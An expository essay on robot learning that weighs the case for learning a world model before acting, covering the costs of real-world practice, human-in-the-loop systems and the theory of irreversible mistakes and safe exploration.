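# The cost and irreversibility of real-world experience in robot learning, and the case for learning a model first

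## The argument for learning a model before acting

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. This is practical in a video game, where a program can play millions of rounds quickly and at little expense, and start afresh after every loss. But a physical robot's attempts take real time, wear out the hardware and often need a person standing by, and an attempt that goes badly may break something for good. Many researchers conclude that a robot should first learn a model that predicts what its actions will do, and practise in that model before it acts on the world.

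That conclusion rests on several separate claims, some about the drawbacks of acting in the real world and some about how well a machine can learn to predict. A reader could accept the claims about acting but doubt the ones about prediction.

### The robot as a learner

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, introduces the subject with a robot that learns to return a table tennis ball. The state, *s*, holds the position and velocity of the ball and of the robot's joints. An action, *a*, might be the torques sent to the motors. At each step the robot receives a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), a single number that the designer defines. Here it might be a point for a good return, minus a small penalty for energy use. The policy, *π*, is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. The transition probabilities, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give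 the chance that state *s′* follows when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. They describe the physics, such as how the ball bounces and how far the arm lags behind its commands.

The notation assumes that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future (the Markov property). Real robots meet this condition only approximately, because their sensors are noisy and quite different situations can look alike on camera.

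The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the total reward it collects on average over a run of *H* steps:

*J*(*π*) = E[*R*₀ + *R*₁ + … + *R*_H]

Many textbooks multiply the reward at step *h* by *γ*^*h*, where 0 ≤ *γ* < 1, so that later rewards count for less. Kober and colleagues are wary of this in robotics because a low *γ* can produce an unstable controller.

If the robot knew *P* and *R* from the start, it could compute a good policy without trying anything, as in optimal control. In reinforcement learning, the robot does not know *P* and must find out by acting. For an arm that bounces a ball on a paddle, Kober and colleagues count 20 dimensions of state and 7 of action. Even a crude division of each state dimension into ten levels gives 10²⁰ states. A robot can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so it must make good use of each real-world sample, that is, each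 recorded step of what it sensed, what it did and what followed.

Model-free methods use the samples to adjust the policy directly, or to adjust an estimate of the long-run reward from each state or action. They make actions that led to reward more likely, without predicting what the world will look like next. Model-based methods use the samples to learn an approximation of *P*, called a world model, which has two main uses. The robot can plan with it by running several candidate action sequences through the model and carrying out the first action of the best one. It then observes the result and plans again, a method called model-predictive control. The robot can also train a policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of steps simulated in the model. Roboticists have long called this "mental rehearsal", and Kober and colleagues trace the popularity of mixing it with real experience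 to the Dyna architecture of 1990.

The term "world model" has since spread to almost anything that generates plausible video. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, use it more narrowly, for a model of

*p*(*x*_{t+1:t+H} | *x*_t, *a*_{t:t+H−1}, *l*)

where *x*_t is the state now, which may be a camera image or something more abstract, *a* is a sequence of actions and *l* is an optional instruction in words. What they insist on is that the predicted future must change in the right way when the action changes. A model that produces a handsome video of a cup sliding across a table, whichever way the arm moves, is of little use to a robot. *PAN 2* (2026), which presents one such model, adds three conditions for an agent that is to practise inside it. The model has to carry the state over from one action to the next, hold back information until the agent does something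 to reveal it, and keep whatever lay behind a door once the agent has opened it.

The two families are not sharply separated. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a world model can be extracted from the policy of a sufficiently general agent, and that better performance on harder goals requires a more accurate model. An agent trained without an explicit predictor may therefore still learn an implicit one. But the result applies to agents that are already capable, and leaves open whether an agent should learn its model before acting or through acting, which is the subject of the argument below.

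### Four premises

Set out in steps, the case for learning a model first runs as follows.

1. Real-world samples are expensive.
2. Some mistakes are permanent, and later success does not repay them.
3. A robot can learn a useful world model from fewer samples, or from cheaper ones, than it would need to learn a policy by trial and error.
4. What the robot practises in the model still works on the physical machine.

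Therefore the robot should learn the model first and practise in it.

The strength of the premise about expense depends on prices. Kober and colleagues speak of a "curse of real-world samples" because hardware needs repair, somebody has to put the pole back on the robot's hand each time it falls, and nobody can run a physical task faster than real time. This premise would weaken if robots became cheap and sturdy enough. Permanent mistakes would still matter, because even a cheap trial could destroy the object that the task is about.

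A model may be easier to learn than a policy because each attempt provides more information. When a robot pushes a cup, a trial-and-error learner receives only a reward, a single number that may be zero on most attempts. A world model's prediction can be compared with the whole next observation, even when the attempt fails. The model can also learn from data that the current policy did not produce, and it remains useful when the task changes, because the cup still slides in the same way. However, learning a model first doesn't guarantee that the robot will need less real-world experience. Kober and colleagues report that model-based methods often need less real interaction, but that building a sufficiently accurate model of a robot and its surroundings can itself take very many samples.

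Roboticists have worried longest about the premise that a policy learned in a model will transfer to the physical robot. Small prediction errors build up over a rollout, and a policy may learn to score well by taking advantage of the model's errors, a failure called model exploitation.

The last two premises must also both be true of the same model. A rough model may take little real experience to learn but be too inaccurate to practise in, while an accurate one may take as much real experience as learning the policy directly. Much of the disagreement about world models in robotics is about which tasks, if any, allow a model that is accurate enough to practise in but takes much less real experience to learn than the policy would.

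### Strong and weak versions

"Learn the model first" can mean two things. On the strong reading, the robot does not act until its model is good. On the weak reading, it repeatedly acts a little, uses the new samples to improve the model, and does as much of its practice as possible in the model before acting again.

Expense alone supports only the weak version, since a few real trials are worthwhile if they improve the model enough. The risk of permanent mistakes favors the strong version, because a robot that alternates between acting and improving its model takes its first real actions when the model is at its worst and the robot is least able to predict a disaster. But under the strong version it is hard to know when the robot should start acting, because it is hard to establish whether a model predicts a particular arm's effects on particular objects without moving the arm.

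Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, has argued the general case most forcefully. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he called real interactions "expensive and dangerous" and proposed that agents learn as much as they can by observation, so that a new task requires few risky trials. In his example, a self-driving system that learns by reinforcement may need thousands of trials to discover that taking a bend too fast ends in a skid, whereas a human learner already knows enough physics to expect the skid and slow down. LeCun traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to control engineers, who have planned with predictive models since the 1950s.

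In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun said that almost no current systems that take actions can predict the outcomes of those actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), contrast two designs. One maps a state straight to an action, with no way to predict the effect. The other searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome meets the goal, and rejects sequences whose predicted states break a safety constraint. *AI for the Real World* (anneliesgamble) quotes him in an interview as saying that predicting consequences "is the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

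These are LeCun's convictions, and both he and the interviewer's firm have a stake in the company that sells the remedy he proposes. They also address a slightly different question from the strong version of the argument. LeCun requires an agent to predict the consequences of each action before taking it, which a robot could do from its first day with a poor model that it corrects as it goes. His position on the order of learning is more moderate than his slogans. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, but he would still use it when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. The robot then uses the prediction error to correct its world model or its critic, the component that estimates future costs, so this learning can happen only once the robot is acting.

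Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) described a model that would train mostly by passive observation and "less often by interaction". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun compared the world model to a scientific theory, which lets one run a virtual experiment and then check the result against the real one.

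Most of the published argument is for the weak version. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue for a system that switches between learning from observation and learning from action, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Learning from action takes enormous numbers of trials, while learning from observation alone makes it hard to tell causes from correlations. They point out that infants learn to walk mainly by trying, since they do not begin by imitating the way adults move. Well before the present wave of world models, Kober and colleagues concluded that real experience is costly but that learning in simulation usually cannot replace it altogether. The strong version is therefore best understood as a limiting case that becomes attractive where a single error would be ruinous.

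### Eight pushes

A small example shows how a model can help and how it can do damage. Suppose a robot must push a cup onto a tray and has eight pushes to choose from. One push slides the cup onto the tray, one knocks it off the table and breaks it, and the other six leave it where it was. The robot does not know which push is which, so it tries them in random order, without repeating any, until the cup is on the tray or on the floor.

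The six idle pushes only use up time, so the outcome depends on which of the two effective pushes comes first. By symmetry, each is equally likely, so the probability that the cup breaks before the robot succeeds is 1/2.

Now give the robot a world model that flags one push as harmful before the robot has touched anything. With probability 0.9 it flags the push that really is harmful, and otherwise it flags one of the six idle ones. The robot leaves out the flagged push and tries the remaining seven in random order. If the flag is right, the cup is safe. If it is wrong, both effective pushes are still among the seven and the odds are even again:

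0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05

The model cuts the risk of breakage to a tenth of what it was, but it saves far less in samples. If someone could restore the cup after every fall, random search would need 4.5 pushes on average to find the right one, and ruling out one wrong push would reduce that to 4. Nearly all of the model's value in this example comes from preventing the permanent mistake.

The result depends on where the model's errors fall. Suppose that when it misses the harmful push, it flags the successful one instead. Such an error is easy to imagine, because those two are the only pushes that move the cup at all, and a model that predicts movement well but stopping distance badly would confuse precisely that pair. The robot now avoids the one push that would have ended the search happily, and works through the others until it reaches the one that breaks the cup. In that situation the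 cup is certain to fall, where a robot with no model would have had an even chance. Over all cases the risk becomes

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

which is double the earlier figure, though still well below 1/2. Giving up early helps only in part. A robot that stopped after three pushes would, with the successful push ruled out, still break the cup with probability 3/7, and it would never complete the task.

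The difference becomes serious when the model is less accurate. Let *q* be the probability that the model correctly flags the harmful push. If it flags an idle push whenever it is wrong, the cup breaks with probability (1 − *q*)/2, which is never worse than having no model. If it flags the successful push instead, the cup breaks with probability 1 − *q*, so a model that is right less than half the time is worse than none. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish between these two models.

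The source of the model's 0.9 also matters. A model that learned from recordings of other cups on other tables can protect the robot's cups with little or no breakage during training. But if the robot had to push several dozen of its own cups onto the floor to learn what happens at the edge of a table, learning the model first only made the breakage happen earlier.

### Three objections

*General agents contain world models* recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from sensing and acting without any explicit representation of it. Some object on more practical grounds that real practice has become cheap enough for robots to learn on the job. Others accept the need for practice outside the real world but hold that simulators with physics hand-written by engineers serve the purpose better than learned models.

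## What a real-world sample costs

Whether robots can now feasibly learn on the job depends on what each real-world attempt uses up. Each attempt takes robot time and human labour and wears the hardware, and the objects have to be put back afterwards. The robot also changes slowly, so old samples describe it less accurately over time.

### Time, wear and labour

Kober and colleagues concluded in 2013 that, because of the "curse of real-world samples", limiting the time a robot spends interacting with the world often matters more than saving memory or computation.

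A robot that records ten steps a second needs 2.8 hours to collect 100,000 steps and 278 hours, or eleven and a half days of continuous operation, to collect ten million. At 50 steps a second, 100,000 steps take only 33 minutes, so readers can't tell how much robot time a sample count represents unless the recording rate is also given.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews several years of experiments and reports that learning to walk often took tens of millions of samples, which could mean months of collection on a physical robot. Better algorithms had already reduced the data needed by then, and one four-legged robot had learned to walk from scratch with two hours of its own data.

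These figures leave out the time between attempts. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms that learn with an operator standing by, timed one session of 200 attempts at routing a cable. The session lasted about 5.2 hours, three times as long as the 104 minutes of recordings. Each attempt took about 31 seconds of recorded movement and another minute of placing objects, resetting and pausing. At that ratio, ten million steps at ten a second would take 833 hours, or more than twenty working weeks. One session with a rope and two clips is weak evidence for a general rule, and the ratio would be lower for a task that resets itself.

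The cost of wear is harder to estimate. A robot that explores by adding random noise to its actions moves jerkily, which strains motors and gearboxes, and a robot that cannot yet balance falls over repeatedly. Even gentle work causes wear. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on a gripper's fingers cut the performance of their best grasping policy by 5% within as few as 800 grasps, which take less than three and a half hours at four grasps a minute.

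Wear also contributes to drift, as does temperature, by changing how a robot responds to commands. Kober and colleagues warned that learning may therefore never finish and may have to keep adapting to these changes. Ibarz and colleagues reported that, in extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks. The surroundings change too. During round-the-clock collection, the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, leaving the robots with very dark images. Drift weakens the case for real practice because samples become less useful as they age, but it also affects learned models, since a model fitted to last month's recordings predicts how the robot behaved last month.

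Collecting real-world samples also takes human labour. In one experiment that Ibarz and colleagues describe, someone had to put a hockey puck back in front of the stick. In another, someone had to carry a legged robot back to its starting point whenever it reached the end of a five-metre workspace. Both experiments stopped because the people resetting them began to have back pain. The experiments produced only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials.

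A robot can do some resets without a person's help. If the task is to grasp objects from a bin with raised sides, the robot can open its gripper over the bin and start again. Other resets are as hard as the task, since a robot that practises screwing on a cap must also be able to unscrew it. Some tasks, such as cutting or welding, can't be reset, so each new attempt needs new material.

### A ledger for every attempt

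Most methods for choosing what a robot should practise next count attempts, as if every attempt cost the same. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured the costs instead. They built a small six-motor arm from 3D-printed parts and trained two policies for it from demonstrations. One moves a cube from the table to a tray and the other moves it back. Each task resets the other, so the arm can run unattended until it knocks the cube out of reach. For attempt *n*, the system records

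*c*_n = (*t*_n, *d*_n, *h*_n)

where *t* is the time in seconds, *d* is the total angle through which the joints turned, and *h* is the number of times a person stepped in. Joint travel stands in for wear, although the two researchers have not yet related it to motor current or temperature.

They propose that a robot choose its attempts so as to maximise

E[Σ (*G*_n − λ_t *t*_n − λ_d *d*_n − λ_h *h*_n)]

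Here *G*_n is how much the attempt improves skill, and each λ is the weight the operator gives to a second of robot time, a unit of joint travel or an interruption.

The time each attempt takes can change which task a robot should practise. Suppose that an attempt at one task takes 18 seconds and raises its success rate by 2 percentage points, while an attempt at another takes 48 seconds and raises its success rate by 3. If only the number of attempts matters, the robot should practise the slower task. But if a second of robot time is worth more than a thirtieth of a percentage point, it should practise the quicker one, because the slower task takes 30 more seconds to gain 1 more percentage point.

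In its first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. The failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds during which a policy was moving the arm. At the end, the gripper hovered a centimetre or two above the cube twice in a row without closing on it. The scheduling rule would have kept selecting the same task, taking 48 seconds each time, because no other action was available.

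An obvious remedy is to call a person after two consecutive failures. Telrandhe and Sharma compared that rule with simply carrying on, over 51 minutes of robot time:

| | Carry on | Call for help after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

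Five sessions are too few to establish that calling for help is worse, although it looks worse on every measure. The gap in success rates could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Most of the extra human time had little to do with the rule. Of the 10.4 seconds, 7.1 were spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including a single repair of 130 seconds.

Failures did not come in streaks. A placing attempt straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times in 13, about the same rate as placing attempts overall (28 in 47), so there was little for a person to fix. The researchers replayed the logs with a rule that weighed the likely gain from a reset against the human time it took, and the rule never triggered a request for help. A reset took about 8.8 seconds of human time, and a success was valued at 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of human time counted the same as a second of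 robot time, help would have had to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. The estimated gain was negative at all ten decision points.

That test used recorded data, and the rule that accounts for cost has not yet controlled the arm. The two policies were also frozen, so the experiment measures the cost of practice but does not show that a robot learns faster when it takes that cost into account.

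The ledger also shows that about a quarter of all robot time went on returning the arm to its home position and waiting for the camera system to locate the cube, which a count of failures would miss. The arm had to return home because every demonstration had started there. Without that step, the placing policy failed all five times it ran in the loop.

Still, human attention came to only about 5% of robot time under the better rule. This supports the view that robots can practice with little human supervision, at least when the object is a cube and the likely accidents are no worse than the cube rolling away.

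### The price of a demonstration

The small arm started from 43 demonstrations of placing and 76 of retrieving, rather than learning its tasks by trial and error. Most of the systems that now seem to need little real-world practice also start from demonstrations, which are themselves real-world samples and take a lot of effort to collect.

The usual way to record robot demonstrations is teleoperation, where a person steers the robot through the task while the system stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that no comparable public stock of robot recordings exists. Each recording needs a physical robot and a person to control it, and some companies now run halls full of people whose only job is to make them.

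Teleoperation is valuable because it collects data on the robot that will use them, so the data contain only movements that robot can make. But it is clumsy. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate handling hard to demonstrate, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful for training. Accidents also happen when an operator forgets about the robot and makes a sudden movement that it cannot follow.

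Teleoperation also scales worse than unattended practice, because one person can watch several robots practise by themselves but can steer only one at a time. An hour of demonstration therefore takes at least an hour of skilled labour, and more once bad recordings are discarded.

### Learning a task in an afternoon

The best-known evidence that real-world practice has become practical is HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns no world model. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower.

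To begin training, a person steers the robot for around five minutes to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure. The system learns from these images to recognise a completed task, so that it can generate its own rewards. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise.

As it does so, it learns a critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which here estimates future reward. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

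*r* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the reward just received and *a′* is the action that the policy would take in the next state, *s′*. In this way the reward at the end of a successful attempt gradually raises the value of the steps that led to it. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Each batch of training data comes half from the human recordings and half from the robot's own practice, and the system reuses old samples many times over.

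A person watches throughout, with a hand-held controller ready. If the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it could not recover from, the person takes over for a few steps and then hands back control. The system stores these corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Early in training, the person intervenes often and at length. Later the corrections become short, and on the tasks with plotted training curves, they eventually stop.

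All the policies succeeded in all of their evaluation trials, usually 100 per task, while policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, though the timing belt took six. The twelve policies with a stated training time needed just under 24 hours in total. The practice did not wreck the parts, since the computer started up after the robot had assembled its motherboard with the learned policies.

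Human help was essential to this. When Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections on three tasks, the robot never succeeded. With ten times the usual number of demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card, 0% on a car dashboard and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. HIL-SERL therefore reduces robot time by relying on human attention. Some of the work of resetting also moves into the design of the task. For instance, the memory card counted as inserted before its lock clicked shut, so that the robot could easily pull it out again.

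How much attention the method needs is surprisingly hard to find out. Ankile and colleagues compiled the budgets of several systems that train on physical robots, among them SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, ConRFT, which fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, and RL-100, which practises without corrections. A selection from their comparison, with their own method in the last two rows:

| System and task | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Robot time |
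|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, routing a cable | 20 | none | 31 min |
| ConRFT, inserting a wheel | 30 | rate over time only | 60 min |
| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | 20 | rate over time only | 1.25 h |
| HIL-SERL, one shelf panel | 20 | rate over time only | 2 h |
| RL-100, folding a box | 200 | none | 15.3 h |
| RL-100, juicing an orange | 109 | none | 31.5 h |
| Mulligan, threading a nut | 100 | 34,536 human-controlled steps, including demonstrations | 74 min, plus 277 min of tests |
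| Mulligan, routing a cable | 100 | 112,292 human-controlled steps, including demonstrations | 244 min, plus 322 min of tests |

These numbers can't be used as a ranking because the robots, the tasks and the meaning of "robot time" differ. HIL-SERL's hours include scripted movements, deliberate stops and computation, while Mulligan's minutes count only recorded movement. The threefold gap between recording time and session time therefore applies only to Mulligan's rows.

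The corrections column shows that a method that uses little robot time can still require a lot of human labour. Mulligan reports an exact count, and people controlled about half of all the training steps in its two rows. For HIL-SERL and ConRFT, the published figures show how the rate of intervention fell during training, but not how many corrections people made or how long they spent on them.

Short training times also depend on starting each attempt from nearly the same place. In HIL-SERL's shelf task, the arm's starting position varied by only 8 centimetres. Ankile and colleagues tested HIL-SERL in simulation on the task of fitting a square nut over a peg. With the peg fixed and the nut placed within a strip about 12 centimetres long, the method reached a 94% success rate. When the nut could lie anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres and the peg moved too, the rate was 2%. A simulated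 operator may help less than a real one, but the set-up is unlikely to account for a drop that large.

Their remedy is to choose starting positions more carefully. One policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If an operator places the objects at random, most of the supervised attempts go to cases the robot can already handle. Mulligan returns to positions where the policy has just failed and uses the remaining attempts on positions far from any it has tried. After a serious mistake, the operator corrects it and then demonstrates the whole task again from the same start, because a correction alone would teach the robot only how to recover.

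Together with a critic that picks the best of several proposed actions, this raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that learns from corrections, with the same number of supervised attempts. Each attempt is more useful, but it takes the operator no less work and possibly more, since every object has to go in a specified place.

Robot time is therefore no longer a convincing reason to avoid real practice for short tabletop tasks. A world model that halved HIL-SERL's two hours would save only an hour. It would be more useful if it removed the need for a person to watch, or if it allowed the same experience to be used for many tasks and starting positions, since Luo and colleagues still train each policy from scratch.

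### Practice as part of the job

Practice also costs less if the robot does useful work while it learns. The company Physical Intelligence does this with π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that improves through a method called RECAP. Robots running the model folded laundry, made espresso and assembled packaging boxes used in a factory (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025).

The robot first runs its current policy on the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain before the task is complete. These estimates can be used to judge individual actions, even within a failed attempt. An action gets the label "positive" if the outlook after it is better than expected by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise.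 Corrections by people always count as positive.

RECAP then retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. The policy learns both kinds of action, and when the robot goes back to work, the system sets the label to positive so that the policy produces the good kind. Discarding the failures would throw away most of the experience of a robot that often fails.

On the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections, raised the number folded per hour by 50%. Boxes needed more attempts, with 600 autonomous and 360 with interventions in each round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

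This is real-world practice on a much larger scale than HIL-SERL's. The tests allowed ten minutes per box, and if all 960 attempts in a round had taken that long, they would have required 160 robot-hours. Using several robots shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the total robot-hours. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still label the outcomes, intervene and reset the scene, and they thank their robot operators and the technicians who maintain and repair the machines.

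The largest cost is the data for the model's initial training, which used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. At 2,000 working hours a year, each 10,000 hours of recordings takes one person at least five years. A company can spread that expense over all the tasks the model will learn, which reduces the cost of each one. But a laboratory that counts only the last few hundred attempts will badly underestimate the labour they depend on.

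Several robots can also share the work of collecting data. In a grasping project that Ibarz and colleagues describe, seven arms collected data around the clock for a few months under one human operator. A policy trained on about 500,000 recorded grasps succeeded on 86% of unfamiliar objects, and another 28,000 grasps during further training raised that to 96%. Using seven arms instead of one cut the calendar time to a seventh and let one operator supervise all of them, but it took the same number of robot-hours and put wear on seven grippers. The arrangement worked because the arms could reset a bin of objects without help.

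Later fleet systems extend this to robots that are already at work. Ankile and colleagues place RECAP alongside LWD, a 2026 method that improves a vision-language-action model over successive rounds of supervised deployment. In their own experiments, with an operator ready to step in, robot and human together completed 98% of 1,009 training attempts, even though the early policies often failed by themselves. The exceptions were mistakes the operator could not correct, such as an object knocked off the table. This suggests why an employer might tolerate a robot that is still learning: the operator still has to be paid, but much of the practice produces finished work.

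## Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a robot knocked an object off the table in the Mulligan experiments, the operator could not save the attempt, but training continued. The case for learning a model first rests on the assumption that some mistakes are worse, because they are permanent and later success does not make up for them. How many mistakes are permanent depends on how the word is defined and on who is available to help.

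### What counts as irreversible

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state reversible if some policy can take the robot from it back to the states where training starts, and irreversible if no policy can. The paper's example is an arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot reach the floor. Every state after that is irreversible until somebody intervenes.

Taken literally, this definition would make nearly everything irreversible. A gear permanently loses a little metal with every turn, so no robot returns to exactly the state it left. The definition is useful only if the state description omits differences that do not yet affect the task.

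A mistake can also take a long time to undo and still be reversible. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes how hard it is to get around an environment by its diameter, *D*. This is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. *D* is large if a wheeled robot can roll down a ramp that takes an hour to climb back up, and infinite if the robot can fall into a pit with vertical sides.

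Whether a mistake can be undone is a different question from whether it ends a training episode, because episodes are part of the training set-up and not of the world. A simulator returns the robot to the start after every attempt, so a learner can fall into the same pit any number of times. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also gives the learner an explicit rollback operation, which cut catastrophic failures by more than 99% in two benchmark environments. It leaves a physical equivalent to future work, and it is hard to imagine one for a broken cup. An episode can end in failure even when nothing irreversible has happened. *RESETTLE* (2026), which tests a method for correcting a robot in mid-task, reports cases where the correction began too late for the robot to finish within its allotted steps.

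A person can fix some mistakes that the robot cannot. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) groups these as "intervention-requiring failures", such as spilling water, breaking glass, knocking an item out of reach and damaging the arm by hitting something. The label is practical, but it covers very different losses. Somebody can pick up an item in seconds, but can only replace a broken glass, not restore it.

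### Three hard cases

Whether a robot can recover from dropping a cup depends partly on how the cup lands. If it lands upright within reach, the robot can pick it up again. If it lands on its side, recovery depends on the robot's skill and on how a person may help. *ARMADA* (2025), a study of robots that share control with human operators, notes that a mug lying on its side makes the task difficult even for the operators. Someone who could reach in by hand would just stand it up. *RESETTLE* found that dropping an object does not always make an attempt fail, and that the exact configuration and the timing of the correction matter. If the cup shatters, nobody can restore it, though most cups can be replaced.

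Most failures seem to be recoverable. *Learning from Failure* (2026), a study of robots that improve with the help of human videos, sorted 37 failed attempts by the state of the scene when the error began. The robot could still have completed the task in 29 of them, but in the other eight the scene had changed too much.

No policy can restore a worn gear, but a technician can replace it, which means buying the part and losing some hours of work. Every movement adds a little wear, so there is no single bad action to avoid.

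Whether an undamaged robot wedged under a shelf can be recovered depends partly on where it is. Somebody in a staffed laboratory can pull it out within a minute, but in a locked warehouse it is stuck until morning, and on Mars it is stuck permanently. A more skilful policy might also free the robot, so the same position can be irreversible this year and reversible after a software update.

Whether a state is irreversible therefore depends on which policies the robot has, who may intervene and how much they are willing to spend. If a person can repair the damage at an acceptable price, the mistake is an expense, to be counted with robot time and wear. The premise about permanent mistakes holds only where repair is impossible or costs more than anyone would pay.

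### Why exploration guarantees assume forgiveness

A Markov decision process is the formal model of reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. They explain this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Other authors use the word more strictly. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, reserve "ergodic" for a narrower class and call an environment with finite diameter "communicating", which is close to what Moldovan and Abbeel mean by "ergodic".

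Many exploration algorithms depend on this property because they direct the robot toward whatever is unfamiliar. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any action whose effects the robot has not yet learned well. The robot tries the action and either finds something good or learns that the bonus was too high. In an ergodic environment, if the action disappoints, the robot loses roughly the time it takes to return.

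Jaksch and colleagues put a figure on that cost. Their measure is regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. For an environment with *S* states and *A* actions per state, they give an algorithm whose regret after *T* steps is at most of the order of

*D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T*)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Because of the square root, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. But the bound also contains *D*, and when *D* is infinite it guarantees nothing.

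An infinite diameter makes learning harder even when there are no traps. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers a learner that can settle for an average reward of 1/2 per step or keep trying to reach a state that pays 1. Reaching that state takes 1/*ε* steps on average, and if *ε* is zero it cannot be reached at all. A learner without prior knowledge cannot tell a very small *ε* from zero, so it has to keep spending time trying to reach a state that may be unreachable. Its regret must therefore grow faster than the logarithmic rate that is otherwise possible.

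People learning to control dangerous machines explore cautiously. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a model helicopter who barely lifts it off the ground, lands it immediately, and for a long time flies low enough to land safely by switching off the motor. They also simulated a Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. The rover soon got stuck in a crater when it used an ordinary exploration method. With a cautious method that had a 98% safety requirement, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain over the same 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in entropy (7,680 against 3,214). Caution can speed up learning where a robot could get stuck, because a stuck robot collects no new data.

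### Being able to get home

Requiring certainty of return would keep most robots from moving at all, because there is nearly always some unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel settle for a probability, *δ*, which the user chooses. An outbound policy *π*_o is *δ*-safe if there is a return policy *π*_r such that

E_β [ E_{s₀, π_o} [ E_{S_T, π_r} [ *B* ] ] ] ≥ *δ*

*B* is 1 if the robot gets back to its home state *s*₀ and 0 if it never does, so the formula's innermost average is the probability that the return policy brings the robot home from *S*_T, its state when someone recalls it at time *T*. The middle average is over all the possible outward journeys. The outermost is over the robot's belief *β*, which gives a probability to each set of physics the robot still considers possible.

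Informally, a policy is *δ*-safe if the robot can still get home with probability at least *δ* whenever somebody recalls it. Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the recall time is random, and the formula is then a little weaker because it also averages over recall times. A 0.9-safe policy can therefore be certain to strand the robot if the recall comes unusually late.

Checking the condition exactly is impractical in general, because deciding whether any *δ*-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by building a problem in which a return path exists in some possible world only if a logical formula has a solution. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

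Safety is a property of the whole policy, not of individual states, so a list of dangerous states for the robot to avoid is not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with an environment in which two policies take the same action from the start and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other ends in a state with no exit with probability 1. The policies differ in how often they take the risk. Suppose a plank gives way one time in five. A robot that crosses it once and has another way home is safe with probability 0.8, but a robot that keeps crossing back and forth will certainly fall eventually.

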